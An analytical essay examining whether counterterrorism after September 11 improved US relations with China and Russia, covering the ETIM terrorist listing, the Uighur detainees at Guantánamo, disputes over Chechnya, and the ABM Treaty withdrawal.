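In January 2002 the US Customs Service launched the Container Security Initiative, under which American officers check cargo in foreign ports before it leaves for the United States. Shanghai and Shenzhen were among the 20 ports the service most wanted to include. China agreed to take part in July 2003, and an American team began work in Shanghai in April 2005. Hong Kong, a Chinese territory with its own customs service, had a team in place in 2002. Kan, drawing on interviews with the American teams in both cities, describes Hong Kong's customs authorities as more cooperative and efficient.

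China is protective of its sovereignty, so letting foreign officers work in its largest port was a real concession, though a sensible one for a country that wanted its exports to reach American shops without delay. Washington may have made the concession easier by waiting for Beijing's agreement before discussing the initiative with Taiwan, whose port of Kaohsiung was the last of the 20. In November 2005 the two governments signed a further agreement to install equipment in Chinese ports to detect material for nuclear or "dirty" bombs.

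The United States also did small favors for China. It had banned exports of police equipment to China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. According to *U.S.-China Counter-Terrorism Cooperation* (Kan, 2005), Bush waived the ban in January 2002 so that the Shanghai fire department could buy a unit for containing and disposing of bombs.

### Afghanistan and Pakistan

China first pledged $1 million for rebuilding Afghanistan at a conference in Tokyo on January 21, 2002, on top of humanitarian goods worth $3.6 million. Three days later Jiang promised Hamid Karzai, the interim Afghan leader, another $150 million over four to five years. In January 2010, China's foreign minister said that China had given $132 million in grants since 2002 and canceled some debts. By his count, the grants were still below the $150 million promised to Karzai after eight years, though the debt relief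 may make up the difference.

In December 2007 two Chinese companies agreed to develop the Aynak copper mine, a project worth $3 billion to $4 billion and Afghanistan's largest. James Steinberg, the deputy secretary of state, later cited the mine as an example of cooperation. It was cooperation only in a loose sense, since the companies were there for the copper and depended on American and other foreign troops for security.

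Pakistan mattered more to the war, and China was its old friend and arms supplier. Kan points out that President Pervez Musharraf had agreed to side with the United States five days before he met a Chinese envoy on September 18, 2001, though some people credited Beijing with his decision. China sent a vice foreign minister to Pakistan twice that autumn to shore up the decision, according to Pacific Forum, a research institute. In 2002 China also worked in parallel with Washington to keep India and Pakistan from going to war. It would probably have done much of this anyway, because it worried about instability in Pakistan and the safety of Pakistani nuclear weapons.

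### What China withheld

China's armed forces took no part in the coalition. Unlike Pakistan and several Central Asian countries, China did not offer its airfields or airspace. It was also missing from two versions of the Pentagon's list of countries contributing to the war, both published in June 2002. Glaser counts 69 countries on the first, from early in the month, including Eritrea, which had only sent a few people to the American headquarters. Kan counts 50 on the second, dated June 14.

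Only weeks before, the State Department had told Congress that "Beijing has agreed to all our requests for assistance." The two departments' statements were consistent, because the commanders who said that China had given no military help also said that the United States had not asked for any. China could agree to every request because the requests were easy, as with the orchestras that switched to easier music in the example from Downs and colleagues.

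Washington made one harder request in 2009, when Kyrgyzstan was threatening to close the American air base there, asking to send non-combat supplies to Afghanistan through China. Kan reports "no progress" on the proposal. The route had practical problems, because China and Afghanistan share only 57 miles of border, in difficult mountains. It also became less urgent that summer, after Kyrgyzstan relented and Russia opened its territory to military supplies. Still, China did not agree to a supply route even though its relations with Washington were calmer than those of Russia, which agreed to one two years after Putin's Munich speech.

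### What each side gained

The United States gained calmer relations with China. Bush and his advisers had spoken of "strategic competition" with China during his campaign and first months in office. But when Bush met Jiang in Shanghai on October 19, 2001, he told Jiang that "China is not an enemy", according to a briefing by The White House (2001). The presidents committed to a "constructive and cooperative" relationship, to which Bush added the word "candid", and agreed to set up a channel for urgent calls. When Bush announced in December that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, Chinese officials raised their objections privately and responded mildly in public.

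A year later, at a summit at his ranch, Bush called the United States and China "allies in the fight against global terror", according to Pacific Forum's account. Their defense officials resumed formal talks that December, the first since Bush took office.

Beijing gained some relief from American attention. Kan notes that American security policy toward China shifted in the short term from weapons proliferation and encounters at sea to terrorism. Many writers connect this relief with a phrase that Chinese leaders soon adopted, the "period of strategic opportunity". According to Wang's *On the Strategic Opportunity Period in the New Era*, Jiang first used it in a speech at the Communist Party's Central Party School on May 31, 2002. It became official doctrine at the party congress in November. In the English version published by CCTV (2002), the state broadcaster, Jiang called the first two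 decades of the century "a period of important strategic opportunities, which China must seize tightly".

Jiang was talking about economic development, and his sentence does not mention the United States or terrorism. That connection comes from people who have studied the debates behind it. In the late 1990s many in China thought the party had been wrong to put growth ahead of military power. The Center for Strategic Translation's *period of strategic opportunity* explains that two events ended those worries: China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the September 11 attacks, which "diverted American hostility away from the PRC". Wang traces the thinking to remarks by Deng Xiaoping in 1990. The phrase therefore shows that Chinese leaders thought circumstances favored them in 2002, but it is weaker evidence that they attributed this to al-Qaeda's attacks.

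Glaser wrote in July 2002 that the past year had made China more vulnerable. Most countries had rallied behind Bush, Russia had moved closer to Washington, American missile defenses threatened China's small nuclear force, and Taiwan's ties with the American military were growing. A Chinese strategist said of the attacks' meaning for China, "It is the U.S. response that has changed the world," and he did not mean it as good news. The argument that the attacks brought China relief looks stronger in hindsight, because American attention stayed on the Middle East for years.

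If that argument is right, terrorism eased the rivalry by keeping the United States busy with another opponent, a mechanism that the common-enemy hypothesis does not describe. This would have worked even if China had neither felt threatened by al-Qaeda nor restrained itself.

### From "a good start" to complaints

In *Converging Dangers in a Post 9/11 World*, Tenet (2002) told the Senate that February that he thought the fundamentals had not changed, because China was building a competitive economy and a modern military to assert itself as a great power in East Asia. He said China also suspected that the United States was gaining influence in Central and South Asia at China's expense, and disliked that it was encouraging Japan to take a military role against terrorism.

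In late November 2001, American and Chinese diplomats met in Washington but failed to settle a dispute over China's help with other countries' missile programs. A common enemy might have brought the two sides closer on this issue, since Bush treated weapons proliferation and terrorism as twin threats. China had promised in November 2000 not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The Chinese said the promise did not cover contracts signed before it, the Americans said it covered all contracts, and American sanctions on a Chinese firm stayed in place.

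By September 2005 the public praise had cooled. In a speech urging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the world, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Zoellick said that after "a good start" the two countries "can do more together" against terrorism. American officials were also unhappy with the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the regional body led by China and Russia, which had called that July for a deadline on American bases.

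The sharpest complaints were about weapons. In June 2007 the Taliban used Chinese-made HN-5 anti-aircraft missiles in Afghanistan. American officials believed Iran was passing arms to the Taliban, and they asked China to stop selling weapons to Iran. A Pentagon official called Beijing's response "irresponsible" and said partners do not arm the backers of people who kill American troops. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that its sales were "normal" trade with a sovereign state and that its terms barred buyers from passing the arms on without permission.

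The evidence against Beijing was incomplete. China had supplied the same type of missile to Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army, so some of the missiles found may have been decades old. Iran also made a similar missile, and someone had removed the serial numbers from other weapons. An Afghan government spokesman said in September 2007 that he had no evidence of new Chinese arms reaching the Taliban. But in March 2009 the US defense secretary reported to Congress that terrorist organizations in Iraq and Afghanistan had received weapons China had supplied to Iran. Whatever China knew about where its weapons ended up, it would not help the American war by giving up Iran as a customer.

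Counterterrorism cooperation between the United States and China was never deep, and American satisfaction with it declined more clearly than the cooperation itself. American commanders found China's intelligence too vague in 2002, and the State Department, in its reports on 2005 and 2008, wanted China to be more responsive.

### Did terrorism steady the relationship?

Kan wrote, in almost the same words from 2005 to 2010, that counterterrorism "helped to stabilize—even if it did not transform" relations between the two countries. The missile dispute, the arms sales to Iran and the arguments over Taiwan all continued, which supports her view that relations were not transformed. China's defense white papers give a rough measure of how long the better mood lasted. The 2000 edition criticized the United States by name, the 2002 edition did not, and the 2004 and 2006 editions resumed the criticism.

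The first half of Kan's claim is harder to test, because other things were also improving relations. Bush had planned to visit Beijing in October 2001 before the war made him postpone that part of his trip. China joined the World Trade Organization in December, after 15 years of negotiations, and both countries expected to profit. China's leaders were also preparing to hand over power and had little desire for a quarrel with Washington. Relations would probably have recovered from the collision without September 11. The attacks most likely sped up the recovery and made relations warmer, mainly by changing American priorities. If so, Kan is right that the attacks "helped", but they were not the only cause.

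### Contact in 2025 and 2026

Police cooperation between the two countries has picked up again, but on subjects other than terrorism. Kash Patel, the FBI director, went to Beijing in November 2025 to discuss fentanyl, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that no FBI director had held talks in China for 10 years. He returned on July 24, 2026. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official meets FBI director* (2026) lists drugs, telephone and online fraud, child pornography, money laundering and fugitives as areas for cooperation. Although the two countries have no extradition treaty, each handed over a fugitive to the other around the time of the visit, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026).

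Patel told Reuters, in an interview carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the two sides had four working groups and that their officers visited each other in alternate months. None of the groups deals with terrorism. American, Chinese and Dubai police together raided a fraud center in Dubai, which led to 300 arrests. That is closer operational cooperation than any Kan records against al-Qaeda. The cooperation may not last, since China broke off such work after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Jeff Crocker, a retired FBI supervisor, warns that the visits are "great cover" for Chinese spies.

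The two governments may still pass each other warnings about terrorist plots in private, as Washington and Moscow have done. Their militaries are still working on how to manage encounters between their ships and aircraft, the problem that divided them before September 11. In November 2026, officers from both sides met in Shanghai to review the rules for these encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

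## The view that they never faced the same enemy

A colleague of Kolbe's who worked closely with the Russian security services after September 11 joked that the United States wanted Russia in its Global War on Terror, but the Russians only wanted American help in a Global War on Chechnya.

The first explanation for why the cooperation stayed shallow is that the three governments meant different people by "terrorists". The United States meant al-Qaeda, Russia meant the separatists in Chechnya, and China meant Uighur separatists in Xinjiang. Each wanted help against its own enemy and had little reason to make sacrifices to fight the others'. They could work together in Afghanistan because some Chechens and Uighurs had trained there too, but they could do little together elsewhere. If this view is right, the disappointing results are not evidence against the common-enemy hypothesis, because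 the three states never had a common enemy.

### Which Chechens were terrorists?

Bush and Putin discussed the problem in Shanghai on October 21, 2001. According to the White House record, Bush praised Putin for recently inviting Chechen fighters to talks. Bush thought moderate Chechens should get a chance to drive out groups like al-Qaeda. Putin replied that Aslan Maskhadov, the separatists' president, had only 200 or 300 people around him and would have no one left if he got rid of the Arab militants.

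Bush asked Putin, "Do you think every Chechen is a terrorist?" Putin said, "No, but the fighters all are." He called them bin Laden's students and said they even looked like him. He admitted that Russian soldiers sometimes committed crimes in Chechnya, said Moscow was taking steps, and asked Bush not to interfere.

Bush's distinction had a real basis. Lieven (2002) told Congress in *Chechnya After September 11th* that Maskhadov had won the Chechen presidency in 1997 with 65 percent of the vote, in an election that Moscow accepted at the time. His followers had also clashed bitterly with the radicals. But Putin had reasons to distrust Maskhadov, who had failed to control the radicals and criminals when Chechnya was effectively independent. Kidnappers seized about 1,600 people between 1996 and 1999.

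American officials kept talking to Maskhadov's side. In January 2002 they met his foreign minister, Ilyas Akhmadov, in Washington, though they held the meeting outside the State Department's headquarters and said they were seeing him only as an individual. Moscow summoned an American diplomat to complain. Dawn's *Russia protests to US over meeting with Chechen* reports that the Russian foreign ministry asked whether the Americans still divided terrorists into "good" and "bad" ones. A few weeks later Akhmadov, whom Moscow considered a terrorist, publicly endorsed the American war on terrorism. He did so at the State Department's request, according to a Washington Post report quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Chechnya Goes Public in Supporting U.S. Antiterrorism*.

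### Whom Russia lists

Russia was just as selective about America's enemies. In Shanghai, Bush told Putin that Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group backed by Iran, was involved with al-Qaeda, but Putin did not take up the point.

In July 2006 Russia published a list of 17 terrorist organizations that left out Hezbollah and the Palestinian Islamist group Hamas. Yury Sapunov, the FSB's head of counterterrorism, explained in RFE/RL's *Russia* (2006) that the two groups were not trying to overthrow Russia's constitutional order and had no links to armed groups in the North Caucasus, the region that includes Chechnya. A Russian ambassador to Israel, quoted by Brookings, later said even more plainly that, to Russia, a terrorist is someone who intentionally commits acts of terror on Russian territory "or against Russian interests abroad".

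The list did include Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist movement that officially rejects violence, and Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood, which had recently run in parliamentary elections. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Authorities Put Virtual Organizations on Terror List* interprets the omission of Hamas and Hezbollah as a message that Moscow would accept the West's terrorist designations only if the West recognized the Chechen rebels as terrorists. Putin was certainly angry about the Chechens, and that same month he said that if Syria and Iran were state sponsors of terrorism, so was Britain, because it refused to extradite Maskhadov's envoy Akhmed Zakayev. But Sapunov's criteria are enough to explain the omission. Russia also had close ties with Hezbollah's backers and had just received Hamas leaders in Moscow.

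In one version of his interview, Sapunov said that Hamas and Hezbollah used "terrorist methods in their national liberation struggle". The government newspaper cut the phrase, which touches on the dispute that has kept the United Nations from agreeing on a general definition of terrorism. Security Council Resolution 1373 left the term undefined, and governments have been negotiating a comprehensive convention for decades. One of the main obstacles is disagreement over whether the convention should exempt people fighting foreign occupation.

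Russia has continued to decide which groups to list as terrorist according to its own needs. It did not list Hamas after the group attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, even though Russians were among the victims. After the attack, a municipal councillor in St. Petersburg wrote to the prosecutor general to ask what protection Russians could expect, according to The Moscow Times (2023).

In April 2025, the Russian Supreme Court "temporarily" removed the Taliban, which had sheltered bin Laden, from the terrorist register after more than two decades (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian Supreme Court removes Taliban from list of terror organisations* (2025)). Moscow wanted a "full-fledged partnership" with Afghanistan's rulers, including against terrorism, according to JURIST's *Russia court removes Taliban regime from terrorist list* (2025). Seven months later, the same court declared the American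 arm of the Anti-Corruption Foundation a terrorist organization. The foundation, which investigated officials, was started by Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in a Russian prison in 2024 (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's Supreme Court declares Alexey Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation 'terrorist organisation'* (2025)).

### The "three evils"

Russia and China had agreed with each other on a common enemy before September 11. On June 15, 2001, they and four Central Asian states signed the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *Shanghai Convention on Combating Terrorism, Separatism and Extremism*. Chinese officials call its three targets the "three evil forces", or "three evils". The signatories declared that nothing could justify any of the three, whatever the motive.

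Adding separatism changes who the target is. In its annual reports, the State Department counted only politically motivated violence against noncombatants as terrorism, so it defined terrorism by a group's methods, whereas separatism is defined by the goal of a separate state. An armed group that seeks independence but attacks only soldiers is therefore separatist but falls outside the American definition of terrorism. A government that puts separatism and terrorism in one category also has a reason to watch everyone who wants independence, including people who have never hurt anyone.

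China applied the terrorist label broadly. In December 2003 its police ministry published its first list of wanted terrorists, which named four organizations, including ETIM but also the World Uyghur Youth Congress and an information center. Beijing later linked separatism and terrorism to Rebiya Kadeer, an exiled Uighur businesswoman and Nobel Peace Prize nominee whom Bush had met twice. Kan writes that the term "three evils" conflates ethnic, religious and violent activity.

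The category also had consequences abroad. From 2002 the Chinese army held exercises in Xinjiang with Russia and Central Asian countries against "East Turkistan terrorists" (East Turkistan is the Uighurs' name for their homeland). Critics say that China forced several countries, including Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan, to send back Uighurs for punishment or execution. In December 2009 Washington tried to stop Cambodia from returning 20 Uighurs who had asked for asylum. Cambodia sent them back anyway, and the United States suspended a shipment to Cambodia of 200 military trucks and trailers.

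### How ETIM got onto the American list

In December 2001, Taylor, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, said in Beijing that some people from western China had been involved with al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. But he did not accept that the "East Turkestan" forces were terrorists, and he urged China to deal with the region's social and economic problems politically.

The Chinese government published its case the next month in a report that blamed ETIM and other groups for attacks in the 1990s and tied them to bin Laden. On August 26, 2002, Deputy Secretary of State Armitage announced in Beijing that the United States had designated ETIM a terrorist group, which allowed the US government to freeze the group's assets.

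Kan found many reasons to doubt the evidence. No group calling itself ETIM had claimed any of the attacks in the 1990s, and the earliest mention she found of the name was in a Russian newspaper in 2000. Chinese officials did not speak publicly of ETIM until after September 11, and at first they did not blame it for any of the attacks. Their 2002 report described bombings in early 1998 that injured 11 people, but nobody had reported the bombings at the time. Xinjiang's leaders had said the region had no major violent incidents that year, and in April 1998 an official Chinese journal stated the country had no terrorist organizations.

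The American embassy in Beijing suggested that ETIM had planned to attack the American embassy in Kyrgyzstan. The Kyrgyz foreign minister suspected this because one Uighur had a map of embassies in Bishkek, the capital.

Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, insisted that the listing rested on American evidence of violence against civilians and links to al-Qaeda, and was not a concession to China. Armitage weakened this defense when he announced the listing by saying that Washington was grateful for China's support at the Security Council. The listing also came two months before Jiang's visit to Bush's ranch. It was probably in part a concession in return for China's help on other issues. If so, it was a limited one, because Washington refused to list any of the other Uighur groups that China wanted listed.

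### The Uighurs at Guantánamo

The United States held 22 Uighurs in its military prison at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. At least 18 of them had fled Afghanistan for Pakistan after the American bombing began. Pakistanis welcomed them, then lured them into a mosque and turned them over to the American military.

In September 2002, a month after the ETIM announcement, the Bush administration let Chinese officials interrogate the Uighur prisoners. Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, told Congress in 2008 that American interrogators had worked with the Chinese and had woken the prisoners every 15 minutes the night before. The Uighurs said the Americans also gave the Chinese personal files on them and their families. Two members of Congress later asked to interview the prisoners, but the Pentagon refused.

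The interrogations were a significant favor to Beijing that Washington would hardly have done before September 11. But Washington would not give China the prisoners. By late 2003 the Pentagon had reportedly decided that 15 of the 22 could go free, judging that five had been in the wrong place at the wrong time and that ten were low-risk detainees whose enemy was the Chinese government, not the United States. This explanation would predict that judgment. The administration feared that China would mistreat the prisoners, and Powell said in August 2004 that "the Uighurs are not going back to China."

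The United States would not take them either. It asked more than 100 countries to accept them, while China opposed any country doing so. Albania took five in 2006 and refused a Chinese demand to extradite them. In October 2008 a federal judge ordered the release of the remaining prisoners into the United States, but an appeals court reversed the order. Bermuda, Palau and Switzerland accepted another 12 in 2009 and 2010. Five were still at Guantánamo in July 2010.

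Their court cases also exposed weaknesses in the evidence against ETIM. In June 2008, in the case of Huzaifa Parhat, whom the military was holding for alleged affiliation with the group, a federal appeals court found that key claims about ETIM's ties to al-Qaeda and the Taliban came from classified documents that did not identify their sources. Parhat argued that several of the claims came from the Chinese government, which would mean that the United States had been relying on China's own account of its enemies.

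### The removal of 2020

In November 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that he had revoked ETIM's 2004 listing as a terrorist group, which barred its members from entering the United States. Accounts of this decision often describe it as the end of ETIM's 2002 designation, which was separate. The State Department said there had been "no credible evidence" for more than a decade that the group still existed, according to Dawn's *US removes shadowy group condemned by China from terror list*. ETIM stayed on the United Nations list, according to Radio Free's *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China's Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown* (2020).

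The department's explanation is hard to reconcile with some of the record. In April 2009 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Abdul Haq, whom it identified as ETIM's leader. It said he had ordered attacks on Chinese cities hosting the 2008 Olympics and had belonged to al-Qaeda's leadership council by 2005. In 2010 Norway arrested three men over an alleged al-Qaeda bomb plot, and an unnamed European official said they were members of the Turkistan Islamic Party, which Kan treats as another name for ETIM. The explanation holds only if ETIM ceased to exist almost immediately afterward, or if the Turkistan Islamic Party was a different organization.

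Chinese officials accused Washington of a "two-faced approach" to counterterrorism, according to the American Security Project's *China, ETIM, and the Politics of Terrorist Designation Lists*. The accusation is reasonable, because Washington listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) on doubtful evidence when it wanted China's help, and dropped one of the listings when relations were bad.

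### Where the enemies overlapped

Al-Qaeda had links to the fighters in Chechnya, so the claim that the three states never had a common enemy is too strong. The Taliban's government was the only one to recognize Chechen independence. According to the State Department, bin Laden promised money and fighters in October 1999 to Shamil Basayev, a Chechen commander, and Khattab, a Saudi veteran of the Afghan war who led the foreign volunteers. *Russia's Chechnya Conflict* (Nichol 2003) collects this evidence. It also cites the Russian military's estimate that fewer than 2,000 rebels remained, of whom about 250 were foreigners, so by Moscow's own count most of the rebels were locals.

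The Uighurs' links to al-Qaeda were weaker. ETIM's leader, Hasan Mahsum, denied in 2002 that his group had any organizational tie to al-Qaeda or had received money from it. His deputy said in 2004 that they had met bin Laden in 1999, and that bin Laden let some Uighurs train in Afghanistan but did not support their fight against China. If the Treasury was right that Abdul Haq sat on al-Qaeda's council, he joined it later. The Chinese police did not appear to know the group well. Their December 2003 list put Mahsum first, two months after Pakistani soldiers had killed him, and left out Haq, who succeeded him.

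Washington also helped Moscow against the Chechen separatists. It worked to cut off their foreign funding, according to Weiss (2013) in *Tsarnaev Brothers' Impact on U.S.-Russian Counterterrorism Cooperation*. Lieven told Congress that the flow of foreign fighters and money to Chechnya had been severely reduced by the American campaign against al-Qaeda and by Georgia's new willingness, with American military aid, to close the supply routes.

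The governments could even agree on particular groups. In October 2002 Chechen militants seized about 800 hostages in a Moscow theater. The following January Igor Ivanov, Russia's foreign minister, complained of American "double standards" because Washington had not yet listed any Chechen groups, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Seeks Breakthrough with U.S. State Department*. Weeks later, Washington designated three Chechen organizations as terrorist. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Spain then asked the United Nations to add them to its sanctions list. The United States had earlier joined China, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan in requesting the same for ETIM.

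The governments could therefore work together without a shared definition of terrorism. In 2017, American intelligence told Russia about the Islamic State cell in St. Petersburg without the two governments first having to agree on whether Hamas was a terrorist group. The different definitions limited how many cases the governments could work on, but they could still cooperate where both sides named the same people as terrorists.

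### A license for repression

Human rights groups argued that the common label did harm even when it produced little cooperation. Uighur groups said the ETIM listing helped Beijing justify persecuting a whole people. Bush had foreseen the problem in October 2001, when he told Jiang that fighting terrorism could not justify persecuting minorities.

China's "Strike Hard" crackdown in Xinjiang began in 1996 and would probably have continued without September 11, but China's justification for it changed after the attacks. An official journal had denied in 1998 that China had terrorist organizations, but after 2001 Chinese officials described unrest in Xinjiang as part of a global threat. In January 2008, police in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed two people and captured 15 in a raid on alleged terrorists, and found only axes, books and knives.

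The more important question about Chechnya is whether the United States muted its criticism of Russian abuses there. Powell said that he raised abuses with the Russians "at every opportunity". But Weiss reports that Putin offered help after September 11 on one major condition, that the United States end its constant criticism of Russian conduct in the North Caucasus. He writes that American officials described even the botched rescues at the Moscow theater and the school in Beslan as favorably as they could. At the theater, the gas that Russian forces used to sedate the militants killed most of the 120 hostages who died.

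The United States had backed resolutions on Chechnya at the UN Human Rights Commission in 2000 and 2001. In April 2003 it voted for a new one but declined to co-sponsor it. The resolution failed by 21 votes to 15. That same month, the premier of Chechnya's pro-Moscow government linked Russian troops to 300 of the 500 civilian disappearances there in 2002. American pressure might not have stopped the abuses, but Lieven thought that criticism from Washington and from Russia's Chechen allies had already pushed Moscow to try to limit them.

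### Who had the double standard?

Moscow thought the hypocrisy was on the American side, because the United States was using force against the terrorists who threatened it while advising Russia to negotiate, grant amnesties and send development aid. Beijing has made a similar complaint about ETIM. *US 'double standard' on terrorism seen as a hindrance* (Xu 2021), an article in the state-run China Daily, quotes an American commentator who calls the 2020 removal "a political decision" and says that reversing it would be a precondition for closer cooperation.

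Both complaints have some merit. Washington did distinguish between militants partly by whom they threatened, and it changed its position on ETIM when that was convenient. But its advice to Russia was not simply hypocritical, because Chechnya had an elected separatist leader with whom Moscow could have tried to negotiate, and al-Qaeda had no equivalent. Russia and China were at least as selective. Russia excused Hamas and Hezbollah because they did not threaten Russia. Kan notes that Beijing tended to use the word "terrorism" for violence by Uighurs and Tibetans but not for attacks by members of the Han majority.

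The different definitions explain much of why each government offered so little against the others' enemies. They explain less about why American-Russian relations got worse, because the disagreement over Chechnya existed from the start and narrowed for a time. In September 2002 the American ambassador in Moscow, Alexander Vershbow, said that Maskhadov was "losing legitimacy" as a negotiator. By January 2003 Vershbow was saying that international terrorists had "effectively hijacked" the separatist movement, which was close to what Putin had told Bush in Shanghai. Washington was moving toward Russia's view of the Chechens just as the two governments were falling out over Iraq.

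## The view that Washington broke the bargain

The Russian government and several Western writers say the United States and Russia fell out because Washington broke a bargain. In their account, Putin helped the United States in 2001 and expected Washington to treat Russia as an equal, respect its wishes in the former Soviet republics and stop enlarging NATO, but Washington accepted his help and did none of these things.

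The Western writers are mostly realists, who think states act on security and power more than on values. One of them, the American editor James Carden, discusses the newly released Bush-Putin transcripts in The Realist Review's *Missed Chance*. He concludes that the later confrontation was avoidable because "specific policy choices" caused it. He blames neoconservatives in Congress and hawks in the Obama and Biden administrations, and thinks the transcripts improve Bush's reputation. Blaming them is odd, because Bush made or backed every decision that Russia complained about up to 2008.

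If this view is right, the common-enemy hypothesis is incomplete, because a shared danger may start cooperation between rivals but will not sustain it unless they also trade concessions on one issue for help on another.

### What Moscow expected

Lukyanov adds that Russia closed its military facilities in Cuba and Vietnam, besides accepting the American bases in Central Asia. He writes that Moscow considered these major concessions, while Bush sincerely thought any normal country would support the United States without expecting anything in return.

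Dmitry Suslov, another Russian foreign policy analyst, writes in *Russia-U.S. relations* that Moscow hoped to enter the elite Western "clubs" without having to adopt Western political traditions. It expected the NATO-Russia Council to make Russia a NATO member in all but name on most security questions, though without the promise of mutual defense. In the fall of 2001 some in Moscow even thought Russia might become a more important partner for Washington than Europe, because Bush was paying so little attention to his European allies.

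Putin had wanted much of this before September 11, and the attacks gave him a new argument for it. In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2001), the record of the June meeting in Slovenia, he complains that NATO is enlarging and "we have nothing to say about it". He also says that his "new friends deserted me" over Russia's debts, and that Ukraine had been part of Russia for centuries before it was "given away" when the Soviet Union broke up. Kyiv Post's *Declassified Papers Detail Putin's Take on Ukraine in Bush Talks* notes that this bitterness was partly at odds with his pro-Western public statements.

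### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty assumed that a country with few defenses would not dare to strike first, because it could not expect to survive retaliation. In Slovenia Bush told Putin that the treaty "codifies hostility, not stability". He wanted a defense against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, and the treaty restricted the tests he needed. Putin asked exactly what it prevented the Americans from doing and suggested that specialists from both sides look into it.

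On November 8, 2001, five days before Putin arrived in Washington, Bush gave him two options by telephone, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2001). If Russia agreed to unrestricted American testing, the United States would share information and stay in the treaty "for a period of time". If not, Bush would withdraw, which required six months' notice. (Bush was asking for Russia's consent to the testing, although Meduza describes the first option as testing in violation of the treaty.) Putin said the treaty should allow for "needed flexibility", that there were several options, and that he would think about it.

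Bush and Putin did not reach a deal. It is unclear how Bush told Putin of his final decision. The George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Inventory for FOIA Request NW 78134* (2025) lists no conversation between November 13 and December 19, but the library warns that its release is incomplete.

Bush announced the withdrawal on December 13. In his remarks, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, he said the treaty hindered the government in protecting Americans from future attacks, including attacks by terrorists. He thus cited the two countries' common enemy to justify the first decision that Russia held against him.

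Putin replied on television the same day. He called the withdrawal a mistake but said it was no surprise and did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long had missiles that could get through such defenses (Atomic Archive, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, 2001). Within hours, the White House welcomed his statement and agreed that the decision posed no threat to Russia (*Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal*, 2001).

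Other Russians were less relaxed about the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The Christian Science Monitor's *US arms move could spark political fallout for Putin* reports that Kvashnin, the head of the General Staff, warned of "a new spiral in the arms race". It describes the withdrawal as Putin's second setback in barely a week, after a NATO meeting that did not give Russia the full voice it had expected. Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal* reports that some Moscow commentators complained that expected rewards had not come, while Putin avoided such criticism. He told the Financial Times that Russia had been ready to accept "certain modifications" to save the treaty, according to AFP's *Putin Wants To Modify ABM Treaty* (2001).

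Russia did lose something when Washington left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Putin had offered to amend. But he told the Russian public that the withdrawal did no harm, and American officials had little reason to think they owed him anything for it.

### Seven new members of NATO

Putin objected mildly to NATO's enlargement throughout 2002. At a press conference on June 24, he defended countries' right to join but said that he did not think enlargement "improves anybody's security", RFE/RL reported. On November 11, he met NATO's secretary general and said he hoped for "mutual military restraint" in connection with the enlargement, according to the transcript published by NATO (2002).

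Ten days later, at a summit in Prague, NATO invited seven former communist countries to join: Bulgaria, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and the three Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union. Russia's defense minister said his country was treating the enlargement "calmly", according to RFE/RL. Bush flew straight from Prague to meet Putin near St. Petersburg. Fox News' *Putin Questions U.S. Coalition Efforts in Terror War* reported that Putin had not asked for reassurance about the enlargement, but that Bush understood Russians needed it. Standing beside Bush, Putin said that he saw no need for the enlargement but that Russia would "take note" of Bush's position (GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The seven countries joined in 2004.

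Scholars disagree about how much to read into Putin's tone. The political scientist Kimberly Marten argues that Russian statements against enlargement "have not been completely consistent". *The History of Russian Diplomatic Opposition* replies that she points to only two exceptions. Boris Yeltsin, Putin's predecessor, seemed to accept Polish membership in 1993, and Putin said in 2002 that Baltic membership would be "no tragedy".

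The reply is partly fair. Putin never said he approved of enlargement, and in statements in June and November 2002 he called it unnecessary. But he could think enlargement unnecessary without thinking it broke a promise. He was even milder in private. In his April 2002 call about the NATO-Russia Council, he treated enlargement mainly as a problem with domestic opinion, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2002). He did not ask Bush to delay the invitations.

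### Iraq

Putin spent months trying to keep the United States from invading Iraq without the Security Council's consent. At the November 2002 meeting, he and Bush jointly demanded that Iraq comply with the Council's resolution on inspections, and Putin urged Bush not to go further alone. After the two spoke again on February 27, 2003, the Kremlin said that both wanted to step up work in the Council, according to PBS's *Pres. Bush and Russia's Putin Discuss Iraq As Security Council Meets* (2003).

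When Bush telephoned Putin on the morning of March 18, he had already given Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, 48 hours to leave the country. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2003) is the best evidence of how the two presidents handled their disagreement in private. Bush thanked Putin for not stirring up anti-American feeling, which he said was a problem in Paris. Putin answered that the relationship between their countries mattered more than Iraq, and that their personal relationship mattered even more. But he disagreed with nearly everything Bush was doing. He said that joint pressure could have achieved the same result without force, that neither the UN Charter nor international law provided for regime change, and that they should not "substitute the law of force for international law". Bush said that the United Nations could have a role after the war, but that in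 his judgment it "is through".

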